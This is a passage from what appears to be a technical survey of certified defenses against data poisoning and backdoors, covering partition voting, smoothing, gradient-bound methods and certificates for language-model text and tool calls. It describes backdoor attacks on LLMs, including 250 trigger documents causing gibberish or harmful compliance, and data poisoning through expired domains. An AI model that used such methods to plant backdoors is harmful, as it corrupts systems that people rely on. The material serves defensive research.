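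Training must also be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Otherwise, a model whose shard the attacker never touched could still vote differently by chance, and the number of poisoned shards would not limit the number of changed votes. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by sorting the examples in each shard and fixing the random seed.

The proof then takes a few lines. Let the winning label have n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. One added or removed example affects one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is at least n₁ − n₂ − 2k. The winner stays ahead whenever

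n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

No other label can do better than the runner-up, because none started with more votes. If ties are broken by a fixed rule, such as choosing the lower-numbered label, a lead of exactly 2k is also enough when the tie would go to the winner.

Suppose 50 models vote 31 for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for "yield". The lead is 19, so the prediction is safe against 9 changes. If nine votes switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", "stop sign" still wins 22 to 21, but a tenth switch can make it lose. Putting many poisoned examples in the same shard doesn't help the attacker more than putting in one that switches the vote, since the model trained on that shard has only one vote. The proof already assumes the attacker's best strategy, which is to spread the poison over shards whose models vote for the winner. It also assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker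 full control of a model's vote, so a real attacker may need far more than ten.

Replacing a training example counts as two changes because it removes the old example from its shard and adds a new one, which has a different hash and so usually goes to a different shard. Two models may then change their votes. The prediction discussed above is therefore safe against nine additions or deletions but only four replacements.

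This proof uses only the facts that each example influences one model and that each model has one vote, so it holds for any type of model, data or optimizer. An unsuitable choice produces weak models that disagree, which lowers accuracy and shrinks the vote leads, but every certificate remains true. An empirical defense, by contrast, can fail without warning when someone uses it on a new dataset or architecture.

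The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certified radius is the budget of additions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

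With S shards the radius can't exceed S/2, so a large radius requires many shards, which leaves each model with little data. On handwritten digits, the vote with 3,000 shards was still right 93.4% of the time, even though each model learned from about 20 digits and was right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 weakened the models so much that the median radius fell from 9 changes (0.018% of the 50,000 training images) to 5.

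A narrower threat model allows much larger certificates. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can assign shards by image alone. A relabeled example then stays in the same shard and affects one model instead of two. Because the attacker can't alter the images, every model can also learn representations from the whole unlabeled set. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and a median radius of 392 label changes.

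The bagging method of Jia and colleagues also uses a vote, but it trains each model on a random sample of the data. The same example can therefore influence several models, and the certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Levine and Feizi report larger median certified radii for their own method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Covering the trigger as well

A voting certificate compares an ensemble trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, on the same input. For a stop sign with a yellow square, x′, it proves that h(D′, x′) = h(D, x′), so poison within the budget did not change the label of that picture. If the clean ensemble labels the picture a stop sign, the backdoor has failed. But the certificate does not prove that the clean ensemble will give that label, and small changes to an input can cause even unpoisoned models to misclassify it.

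To rule out a successful backdoor, a defender has to prove that the triggered picture gets the same label as the original picture x would have gotten from clean data:

h(D′, x′) = h(D, x) for every D′ in B(D, r) and every x′ in π(x).

Here π(x) contains every version of x that the attacker could produce, such as all images that differ from x in at most three pixels.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, prove this by adding a second check to the vote. After training one model per shard, the defender uses an existing method to test whether each finished model gives the same output for every input in π(x). Such a method might track the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. It sometimes fails to find a proof even though the model is stable, and the defender must then assume that a trigger could change that model's vote. Let N₁ be the number of certified votes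 for the winner, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of uncertified votes for any label. The certified radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

If the check succeeds for 28 of the 31 votes in the earlier example, 11 of the 12 and 5 of the 7, six votes are uncertified. The radius is then (28 − 11 − 6)/2, rounded down to 5, compared with 9 for the picture as received. If too many votes are uncertified, the formula gives a negative number and there is no certificate.

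Zhang and D'Antoni's team tested this on malware detection. The attacker altered three features in 0.1% of the training set, choosing only harmless programs, and later gave malware the same feature values, the trigger, so that it would pass as harmless. The table shows the results for malware with this trigger. In the three rows with a defense, the first two columns count only certified predictions.

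| Defense | Passed as harmless | Identified as malware | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 33.6% | not applicable |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| Check of the input only | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Without the trigger, only 1.97% of the malware passed Deep Partition Aggregation with a certificate, compared with 24.9% with the trigger. The certificates were still correct. They covered the amount of poison the attacker used, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have passed the same triggered programs. The attack picks features that strongly influence malware classifiers, and its trigger apparently misleads some models even without poisoning, which a certificate for the triggered input alone doesn't rule out.

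PECAN's 1.2% are also consistent with its proof, because in those cases a clean ensemble would have made the same mistake on the original malware. The stronger guarantee left most inputs without a certificate.

PECAN works with any type of model that has a method for certifying the input. Zhang and colleagues used small, fully connected networks because the check failed more often on deeper ones. The defender must also set the maximum trigger size in advance. If the attacker alters more features than π(x) allows, the extra protection no longer applies.

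### Adding noise

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to limit an example's influence. The defender trains many models, each on a differently randomized copy of the data, and outputs the most common prediction. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the randomized copies of the clean and poisoned data look similar, so the share of models that make a given prediction can't differ much between the two.

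Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and the defender flips each training label with probability 40% before training a model. If an attacker changes one label, that label has its original value in 40% of the randomized copies instead of 60%. Any given randomized dataset therefore becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. The same limit applies to the probability of any outcome that depends on the randomized dataset, including the trained model outputting "cat". For k changed labels, the factor is 1.5ᵏ.

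If 5% of the models output "cat" for some photograph, five changed labels can raise this to at most 0.05 × 1.5⁵ = 38%, so "dog" keeps the majority. With six changed labels the limit is 57%, so the certificate covers at most five. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the exact worst case instead of this rough limit, and the resulting radius is at least as large.

Levine and Feizi describe an earlier method that smooths labels in this way for linear classifiers. A formula gives the average over all possible noise, so the defender doesn't have to train thousands of models. For other learners, the defender estimates the shares from a limited number of training runs, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Another method adds noise to the pixels of every training image. Its budget is the total distortion across the training set. For 13,007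 images of digits, the largest reported certificate was equivalent to two pixels.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines noise with bagging. For each model, the defender draws a random sample of the training set, then randomly changes some feature values in both the sample and the test input. The noise masks a backdoor attacker's changes to both, and bagging makes it unlikely that any one model is trained on many poisoned examples.

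The method did very well on one easy task, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart. Its certified accuracy was 91.9% against an attacker who could change one pixel in the test image and one pixel in each of 3% of the training images. The earlier method with noisy pixels gave no certificates even when the attacker could change only 1.5% of the training images. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on a large malware dataset, the certified radius was almost zero, because accuracy on these datasets collapses at much lower noise levels.

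PECAN later did better than BagFlip on both, again for triggers that change a single feature. On handwritten digits, PECAN had higher certified accuracy when the attacker modified up to about 0.6% of the data, but BagFlip still certified some images between roughly 1% and 1.6%, where PECAN certified none.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomized algorithms that researchers developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A training algorithm M has this property with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set of outcomes O,

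P(M(A) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ O) + δ,

as Sosnin and colleagues define it in their 2025 paper. An observer who sees the trained model then learns little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. (This ε is unrelated to the share of poison in the bounds above.)

The same inequality limits the effect of poisoning, since replacing one example with a poisoned one changes the training set by one example. With δ = 0, applying the inequality k times shows that replacing k examples can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose that, over the randomness in training, a model labels a picture "stop sign" with probability 90% and gives it the next most likely label with probability 5%. With ε = 0.1, fourteen replacements can lower the first probability to 22% and raise the second to 20%, so "stop sign" remains the most likely label, but fifteen can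 reverse the order. With ε = 1, the certificate covers only one replacement.

To get a small ε, developers usually clip each example's gradient and add noise, as in the gradient shaping defense described earlier. The guarantee concerns probabilities, and training one model gives only one random outcome, so a developer has to train many to find out which label is most likely. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting certificates too weak to be useful and note that they don't cover triggers.

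### Following the poison through training

Voting and smoothing replace the developer's model with a collection of models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes an ordinary training run. The method computes a range guaranteed to contain each parameter's final value, whichever permitted dataset the attacker chooses.

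At the start, each range is a single number, because the attacker can't change the initial parameters. At every training step, the method computes the lowest and highest possible average gradient, g_L and g_U. It takes into account both the poison that might be in the current batch and the effect of any earlier poison on the parameters. With learning rate η, the range for a parameter then changes as follows:

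θ_L ← θ_L − η · g_U and θ_U ← θ_U − η · g_L.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each of the 100 examples in a batch has a gradient of −0.5. Without poison, the parameter moves to 0.05. If an attacker replaces one example and the training algorithm clips all gradients to between −1 and 1, the average gradient is between −0.505 and −0.485, so the parameter ends up between 0.0485 and 0.0505. Without clipping, the replacement could have a gradient of any size, so the parameter would have no bound. Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can shift examples only by a limited amount.

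In the next step, even the clean examples have uncertain gradients because these depend on the parameter, so the ranges keep growing. After the last step, the defender checks whether the predicted label scores higher than every other label for all parameter values within the ranges. If so, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

The ranges are usually much wider than necessary because the method assumes the worst poison for each parameter separately, though no single dataset could be the worst for all of them. Large batches and short training keep the ranges narrow, while deeper networks and more classes weaken the results.

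On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method never had higher certified accuracy than Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 models. The method did better when researchers fine-tuned only the last part of a model that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed a newly added disease, and the attacker could flip the labels of those scans. Certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch. Because this limit applies to each batch, the certificate also covers an attacker who can flip 600 labels in total.

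The researchers can extend the analysis to triggers by letting the test input vary as well. But the scan classifier was so sensitive to changed inputs that its certified accuracy fell below 50% for very small triggers, even without poison.

*Abstract Gradient Training*, from 2025, generalizes the method. Giving each parameter its own range ignores the relationships between parameters, so Sosnin and colleagues also describe shapes that are more precise but take more computation. A polytope, for example, can exclude cases where two parameters reach their highest values together. All versions assume that the initial parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without poison. Deep Partition Aggregation does not need this assumption for the poisoned shards, because its guarantee already allows for their votes being wrong.

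The most precise option is to allow no slack at all. The exact method from 2026, introduced at the start as a way to close the gap between attacks and certificates, gives every training example i a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 if not. One constraint, Σ sᵢ ≤ r, enforces the budget. If the attacker may shift each input value by at most 0.1, another pair of constraints limits the poisoned value x̃ᵢ:

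xᵢ − 0.1sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + 0.1sᵢ.

Further constraints reproduce every prediction, gradient and parameter update in training, and a general-purpose solver then searches for the most damaging attack.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this only on models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On one dataset, which relates medical measurements to diabetes progression, the solver found the best way to alter 50 labels to keep training from converging, and the loss oscillated instead. Such results are most useful for research, because they show which attacks are the worst and where faster methods overestimate the damage.

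### Certifying a detector

Some certificates apply to detecting a backdoor instead of to the predictions themselves. CBD examines a trained classifier and is guaranteed to detect a backdoor under certain conditions, roughly that the trigger is small and still works when random noise is added to the input. The proof also bounds the probability of a false alarm. RPP applies similar reasoning to individual inputs. These guarantees do not contradict the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues, because they cover only triggers that meet such conditions, and other backdoors may go undetected.

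The table shows how closely each method is tied to a particular way of training.

| Method | What the proof covers | Requirements for the learner or optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Average error, approximately | A linear classifier with a convex loss, after an outlier filter |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | One prediction on the input as received | Any learner with repeatable training |
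| PECAN | One prediction, with or without a trigger | Any learner with a method for certifying inputs |
| BagFlip | One prediction, with or without a trigger, at a chosen confidence | Any learner |
| Differential privacy | The probability of each outcome | A randomized training algorithm with the privacy property |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Every reachable set of parameters | A gradient-based optimizer with a fixed start and data order |
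| Exact certification | The true worst case | The same, but so far only for very small linear models |
| CBD and RPP | Detection of certain triggers | Any classifier |

### Certifying generated text

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A voting certificate for the fifth token alone would be misleading, because an attacker who changes the second token also changes the text from which the models predict the fifth. In a February 2026 paper, Ghitu and Wicker address this by having all the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, vote on the second, and so on. The certified radius for the beginning of an answer is then the smallest radius among its tokens. If the first four tokens have certified radii of 9, 6, 7 and 2, the first three together are safe against 6 changes, and all four against 2.

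That is enough to certify stability, meaning that no token changes. The 2k + 1 rule is stricter than necessary for certifying validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a specified harmful output. Ghitu and Wicker therefore introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which computes how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a particular token win.

Suppose 20 models choose the first word of some cleaning advice. Seven vote for "You", six for "To", four for "First" and three for "Wipe". The attacker wants "Mix", as in mixing bleach with ammonia, but no model votes for it. One changed example can move a vote from "You" to "To" and make "To" win, so the word isn't stable against even one change. To make "Mix" win, the attacker has to take votes from the leading words. After four changes, "Mix" has four votes, but "You" or "To" still has at least five. After five changes, "Mix"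 can win with five votes, against four each for "You", "To" and "First" and three for "Wipe". The output is therefore valid against four changes.

In general, let V(c) be the number of votes for token c and V(t) the number for the harmful token t. The attacker needs at least the smallest r that satisfies

Σ max(0, V(c) − V(t) − r + 1) ≤ r, with the sum over all tokens c other than t.

The left side is the number of votes the other tokens must lose for t to win, and the right side is the number the attacker can take away.

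Voting on each token is slow because every model has to wait for the others. The models can instead each write a phrase of several tokens and vote on the whole phrase. This is faster, but if the models word the same idea differently, the votes split and the certificates become weaker.

#### Results for tool calls

The largest experiment concerns agents that call external tools, for instance to transfer money. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model on each shard. They counted any valid tool call other than the ensemble's own as harmful. For the median test request, an attacker would need to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause one of these harmful calls. The highest possible guarantee was about 250 examples, so the models agreed almost completely on at least half of the requests.

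Agreement among the models doesn't make a tool call correct. The ensemble chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data, since all 500 models started from the same pretrained model.

#### Results for preference data

The second experiment concerns training on human preferences, which teaches a model to give helpful and harmless answers. It used 20 shards and three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of test prompts with a certified first token, as a range across the three models.

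| Property and method | Budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Stability, run-off vote | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Validity, simple vote | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Validity, many prompts together | 100% | 100% | 93–99% |

In a run-off vote, every model chooses between the two tokens that got the most votes in the first round. This makes better use of the votes that went to other tokens. The two rows with a simple vote show that requiring only validity helps most at a budget of 5.

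The guarantee in the last row covers a group of prompts together. Certified accuracy normally allows the attacker to prepare a separate poisoned dataset for each input. A real attacker has to choose one dataset for all of them, and the poison that best changes one answer may do little to another. Ghitu and Wicker therefore took 100 prompts at a time and calculated how many could fail under the same attack. Their certificate guarantees that a certain number of answers are safe but doesn't identify which ones, so a user who cares about one particular answer needs the row above.

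With run-off voting, stability certificates covered only about the first eight tokens on average at a budget of 1, and about one token at a budget of 9. The validity test was deliberately hard because it assumed that the model had already written the beginning of a harmful answer, then checked whether poison could make it write the next token. With a simple vote, poison could not make the model continue the harmful text within the first 20 to 25 tokens at a budget of 1, or within the first 8 or 9 at a budget of 9. When many prompts were considered together, the figure at a budget of 9 was still 21 to 23 tokens.

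Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. In the setting where the attack worked best against a single model, the ensemble reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This is encouraging empirical evidence, but it comes from one attack, and the proof does not rule out a more effective attack that poisons the same share of the data.

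As with Deep Partition Aggregation, the certificates apply to the prompt as received. If a prompt contains a trigger, they limit how poison can affect the answer, but they don't guarantee that the model will answer as it would have without the trigger. Nobody has yet combined these text certificates with a check like PECAN's, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

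## What do certificates leave out, and what do they cost?

A certificate, like an empirical defense, protects only against attacks that fit its assumptions. But the certificate's theorem states those assumptions, so a defender can compare them with the actual situation. Often they don't fit. Attackers may be able to change more examples than the budget allows, or they may tamper with something other than the data. Larger budgets also reduce accuracy and require more computing time.

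### Certified budgets and real attacks

When an attacker exceeds the budget, the defender gets no warning. Suppose an ensemble has 500 models, and an attacker has added one poisoned example to each model's shard, which is enough to switch that model's vote. All 500 models then vote for the attacker's label. The defender can only compute the certificate from the poisoned data, and gets the highest possible radius, 249 changes. The certificate is correct, since another 249 changes would not alter the label, but the clean dataset is 500 changes away. A large radius is therefore no evidence that the data is clean, and the defender needs some other reason to believe that the attacker stayed within the budget.

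Researchers have usually expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests attacks get harder as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

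An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, the trigger made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

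Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output, a very simple behavior, because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They did not test whether the backdoor survives later training stages, and additional clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complex behavior may take more poison. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents were barely enough for a weak backdoor in an agent. So 250 documents isn't a general threshold, but a certificate that covers fewer than 250 does not rule out even the gibberish attack.

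Attackers can control many more examples than that. Publishers of large image collections often release only captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the images later. Whoever controls an address at that point also controls the image. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of either of two such collections. For the smaller one, LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. In a local simulation, they replaced 1,000 images without changing the captions, and the trained model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

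The table compares these attacks with some of the largest certificates. The certified figures are medians and count additions and deletions.

| Result | Examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 shards (Levine and Feizi) | 9 | 0.018% |
| Certified: handwritten digits, 3,000 shards (Levine and Feizi) | 509 | 0.85% |
| Certified: tool calls, 500 shards (Ghitu and Wicker) | 249 | 0.5% |
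| Attack: gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Attack: one mislabeled picture (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.00025% |

The certified budgets look generous as shares of the data because they come from small datasets. A vote that covered 250 added documents would need at least 501 shards. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion training tokens that way would leave about 520 million per shard. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Covering 40,000 replaced images in LAION-400M would take more than 160,000 models, because each replacement counts as two changes.

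A near-constant number of poisoned documents does help the defender, because the required number of shards stays the same as datasets grow, so each shard gets more data. The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. In the experiments, 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any of the models. If the same were true of the models trained on shards, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to overturn a unanimous vote of 501 models. But nobody has proved this, so the additional protection is only an empirical expectation.

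Developers can also limit how many examples an attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. But websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. About five months after the release of LAION-400M, 175 million of its images had changed, so a strict check would have discarded more than 40% of the collection.

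Another option is to certify a weaker property, as Ghitu and Wicker do with validity instead of stability. In their preference-training experiment, with a budget of 7 changes, 27% to 59% of first tokens were certified as stable, while 66% to 83% were certified against one particular harmful token. But the defender has to know in advance which outputs would be harmful. That is possible for a list of tool calls but much harder for program code, where a security hole can take many forms.

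### Rare patterns in small shards

Certified defenses lose accuracy partly because, as Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out, they can't rely on features that appear in fewer training examples than the attacker can change. If a model can recognize an unusual dog breed only because of ten training photographs, no valid certificate for its prediction can cover ten deletions.

Voting loses even more than this argument implies. If 100 photographs show the breed and the defender uses 50 shards, each shard gets two on average, but about 13% get none. With 250 shards, 67% get none, so most of the voting models train without a single photograph of the breed. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show the combined effect on common and rare patterns.

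| Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Li and colleagues' ordinary models, trained on all 50,000 images, had an accuracy of about 89%. The accuracy in the first row is almost 20 percentage points lower before any attack, although the two experiments used different networks. With 1,000 shards, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even at a budget of zero.

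Voting loses much less accuracy on handwritten digits, even with 3,000 shards, because digits vary less. The accuracy lost in exchange for a certificate therefore depends mainly on how much data the task needs.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this dependence applies to every defense. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learning method needs at least n clean examples to label an input correctly, no defense given N training examples can ensure the correct label against more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They don't specify the constant.

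The formal version concerns a single input x with most likely label y. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some method outputs y with at least a fixed probability. Then for every method and every N, there is an attack that

- changes, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples, and
- lowers the probability of y to 1/|Y| or less, where |Y| is the number of labels.

In other words, the attack makes the method no better than random guessing. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can add and remove examples. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore the data, such as one that always outputs "cat", because poisoning can't affect them.

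A pure memorization task shows the reasoning. Suppose 1,000 products each have an arbitrary code, and each training example gives the code of one randomly chosen product. The codes are unrelated, so a method can learn a product's code only from examples of that product. After 1,000 clean examples, there is a 63% chance that any given product has appeared, so n is roughly 1,000. A training set of 50,000 examples contains each product about 50 times. If an attacker changes the code in 25 of those examples to the same wrong code, the two codes are tied, and no method can determine which is right. The formula gives N/n = 50, which is correct to within a factor of two. With 5,000 products, n is five times as large, each product appears about ten times, and five changes are enough to create a tie.

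Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this kind of task and for one in which the method only has to learn which label goes with each group of inputs. They also give a more general argument. Suppose the clean data could come from either of two distributions, U and V, that call for different labels on x, and let δ be the total variation distance between them. Telling U from V with reasonable confidence takes at least about 1/δ examples. An attacker can make N examples from U look like examples from V by changing δN of them on average. If δ is 0.001, a method needs at least about 1,000 examples to tell U from V, and an attacker can defeat it by changing about 50 of 50,000 examples.

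However, 1/δ examples is only a minimum. If U and V are bell curves with nearly the same center, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/δ² examples. A defense that uses the median can still tolerate changes to a share of the data roughly proportional to δ, which is more than N/n would allow. The conjecture is therefore safer as a rule of thumb than as a strict limit.

If the conjecture is roughly right, voting over shards is close to the best possible defense. When each model trains on n examples and the top two labels get shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified radius is about

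(p₁ − p₂) · N / (2n).

For CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per shard, a lead of 40 percentage points gives a radius of 10, close to the measured median of 9. Both the conjecture and this formula contain N/n, so a better voting rule can improve the radius only by a constant factor. To get much larger certificates, the defender needs models that learn from less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training each model on more varied altered copies of its images. For similar certified accuracy, the certified budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. Better use of the same data therefore helps, but doubling a budget of 9 gives only about 18 of 50,000 images, far too few to cover the attacks described above.

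The conjecture also considers each input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this may overestimate attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change another. For the same reason, Ghitu and Wicker could certify larger budgets for groups of prompts than for single prompts.

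### The cost of running many models

Training hundreds of models takes less time than one might expect because each one is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 1,000 smaller ones took about five hours. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned and deployed their 500 language models in under two hours.

More of the extra computation comes after training, because every model has to process every input. On a single processor, a tool call took 150 seconds with all 500 language models and 0.3 seconds with one. Running the models in parallel restores the original speed but requires far more hardware.

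Partial fine-tuning reduces the computation needed to run the ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers of each model and trained only the last three. All 500 models share the frozen layers, so the defender can compute them once per input, which leaves 1,513 layer computations instead of 8,000. In the experiment, this made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster. But the partly frozen models learned less and agreed less often, with accuracy falling from 67% to 54% and the median certified budget from 249 to 163.

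Methods that calculate the exact worst case are hard to scale. For a neural network, the program of Sosnin and colleagues needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of neuron, batch example and training step. A small network with 1,000 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples, would need 10 million variables. The time to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so they ran experiments only on very small linear models.

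### Attacks outside the training data

The set B(D, r) contains only datasets, so a certificate based on it doesn't cover an attacker who edits a finished model's weights, the training code or the program that counts the votes. Someone who can change the vote counter can make it return any label without poisoning any examples. A network design with a built-in response to a trigger would also defeat the vote, because every shard's model would share it. The proof assumes that the developer's software and hardware work as intended.

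A poisoned checkpoint is a more likely problem. Suppose the pretrained model that Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned to make their 500 models had contained a backdoor, and that it survived fine-tuning on 100 examples per model. If the prompt contained the trigger, all 500 models would vote for the attacker's tool call, and the certified radius would be 249, the maximum. The certificate would again be correct, because no change to 249 fine-tuning examples could remove the backdoor.

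The Lethal Dose Conjecture favors models that learn from little data. A pretrained model can learn a new task from 100 examples because it has already learned from a lot of other data, but the certificate doesn't cover that other data. To cover it, the developer would have to pretrain a separate model on each shard, which would mean going back to models with 26 million parameters. Levine and Feizi's certificates for changed labels involve a similar trade-off, because their high accuracy depends on shared image representations that the threat model assumes to be clean.

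### Assumptions about the data or the model

Some certificates also require the clean data to follow a particular pattern. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) discusses this problem for regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. Several earlier methods assume that this number is a linear function of the inputs plus random noise that follows a bell curve. A defender can't easily verify this assumption, and if it is false, Hammoudeh and Lowd write, "any guarantee is no guarantee at all." Other methods don't assume any pattern in the data but work only for linear models, which are often less accurate.

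In their voting-based alternative, the defender trains many models on separate shards of the data and outputs the median prediction. Suppose 101 models estimate the price of a house, and 80 of the estimates are at most $300,000. The median stays at or below $300,000 as long as at least 51 estimates do, so an attacker has to push at least 30 of the 80 above that price. If each poisoned example affects only one model, the $300,000 limit holds against up to 29 added or deleted examples. The proof requires no assumptions about house prices or the type of model.

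Hammoudeh and Lowd also relax the pessimistic assumption that one poisoned example fully controls a model. If the defender can prove that it takes at least three changes to push any one of these estimates above $300,000, the attacker needs 90 changes, so the certificate covers 89. This way, they certified up to 50% of predictions when the attacker could corrupt 1% of the training set, and up to 30% at 4%. However, the defender needs a separate robustness proof for each model, and few kinds of model have one that covers both added and deleted examples.

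### Poison aimed at the certifier

An attacker can also make a certificate unavailable instead of trying to break it. When a certifier can't prove that a prediction is safe, a cautious system falls back on something else, such as a human reviewer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, trained models in which a trigger makes certification fail. The certifiers they attacked check whether small changes to an input could alter a finished model's prediction, and don't address poisoning.

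In one version of the attack, the researchers added 1% poisoned images to the training data, each with a white square and a random label. Since the square predicted no particular label, the model's predictions became less confident on images that contained it. For handwritten digits and pixel changes of up to 2% of the brightness range, an ordinary model's certified share fell from 88% to 16% on images with the square, but by only one percentage point on images without it. Testing on clean data would therefore have given almost no sign of the attack. Across all the experiments, the attacks reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points.

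The effect on the whole system depends on the cost of the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs without a certificate. If a human review costs 1,000 times as much as running the model, the average cost is 11 units when 1% of inputs need review and 901 when 90% do. An app store that checks uploads for malware could then run out of reviewers.

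By contrast, when models were trained specifically to be certifiable, the certifier still certified 94% of the images with the square against pixel changes of up to 5%. But these models' average accuracy on such images was only 8.8% across the tested settings, so many of the certificates were for wrong labels. The certificates correctly guaranteed that a small change to the image would not alter the prediction, but the poisoning had already made the prediction wrong.

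PECAN uses a certifier of this kind on each model in its vote. Poison that makes this certification fail would leave more votes uncertified and so reduce the certified radius, but it could not make PECAN issue a false certificate as long as the attacker stayed within the budget. Lorenz and colleagues did not test their attack on PECAN, which came later.

### Budgets measured in time

A limit on the number of poisoned examples makes little sense when an attacker can post as many as they like. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting the attacker's time instead. It measures earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. Within limits on both, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples.

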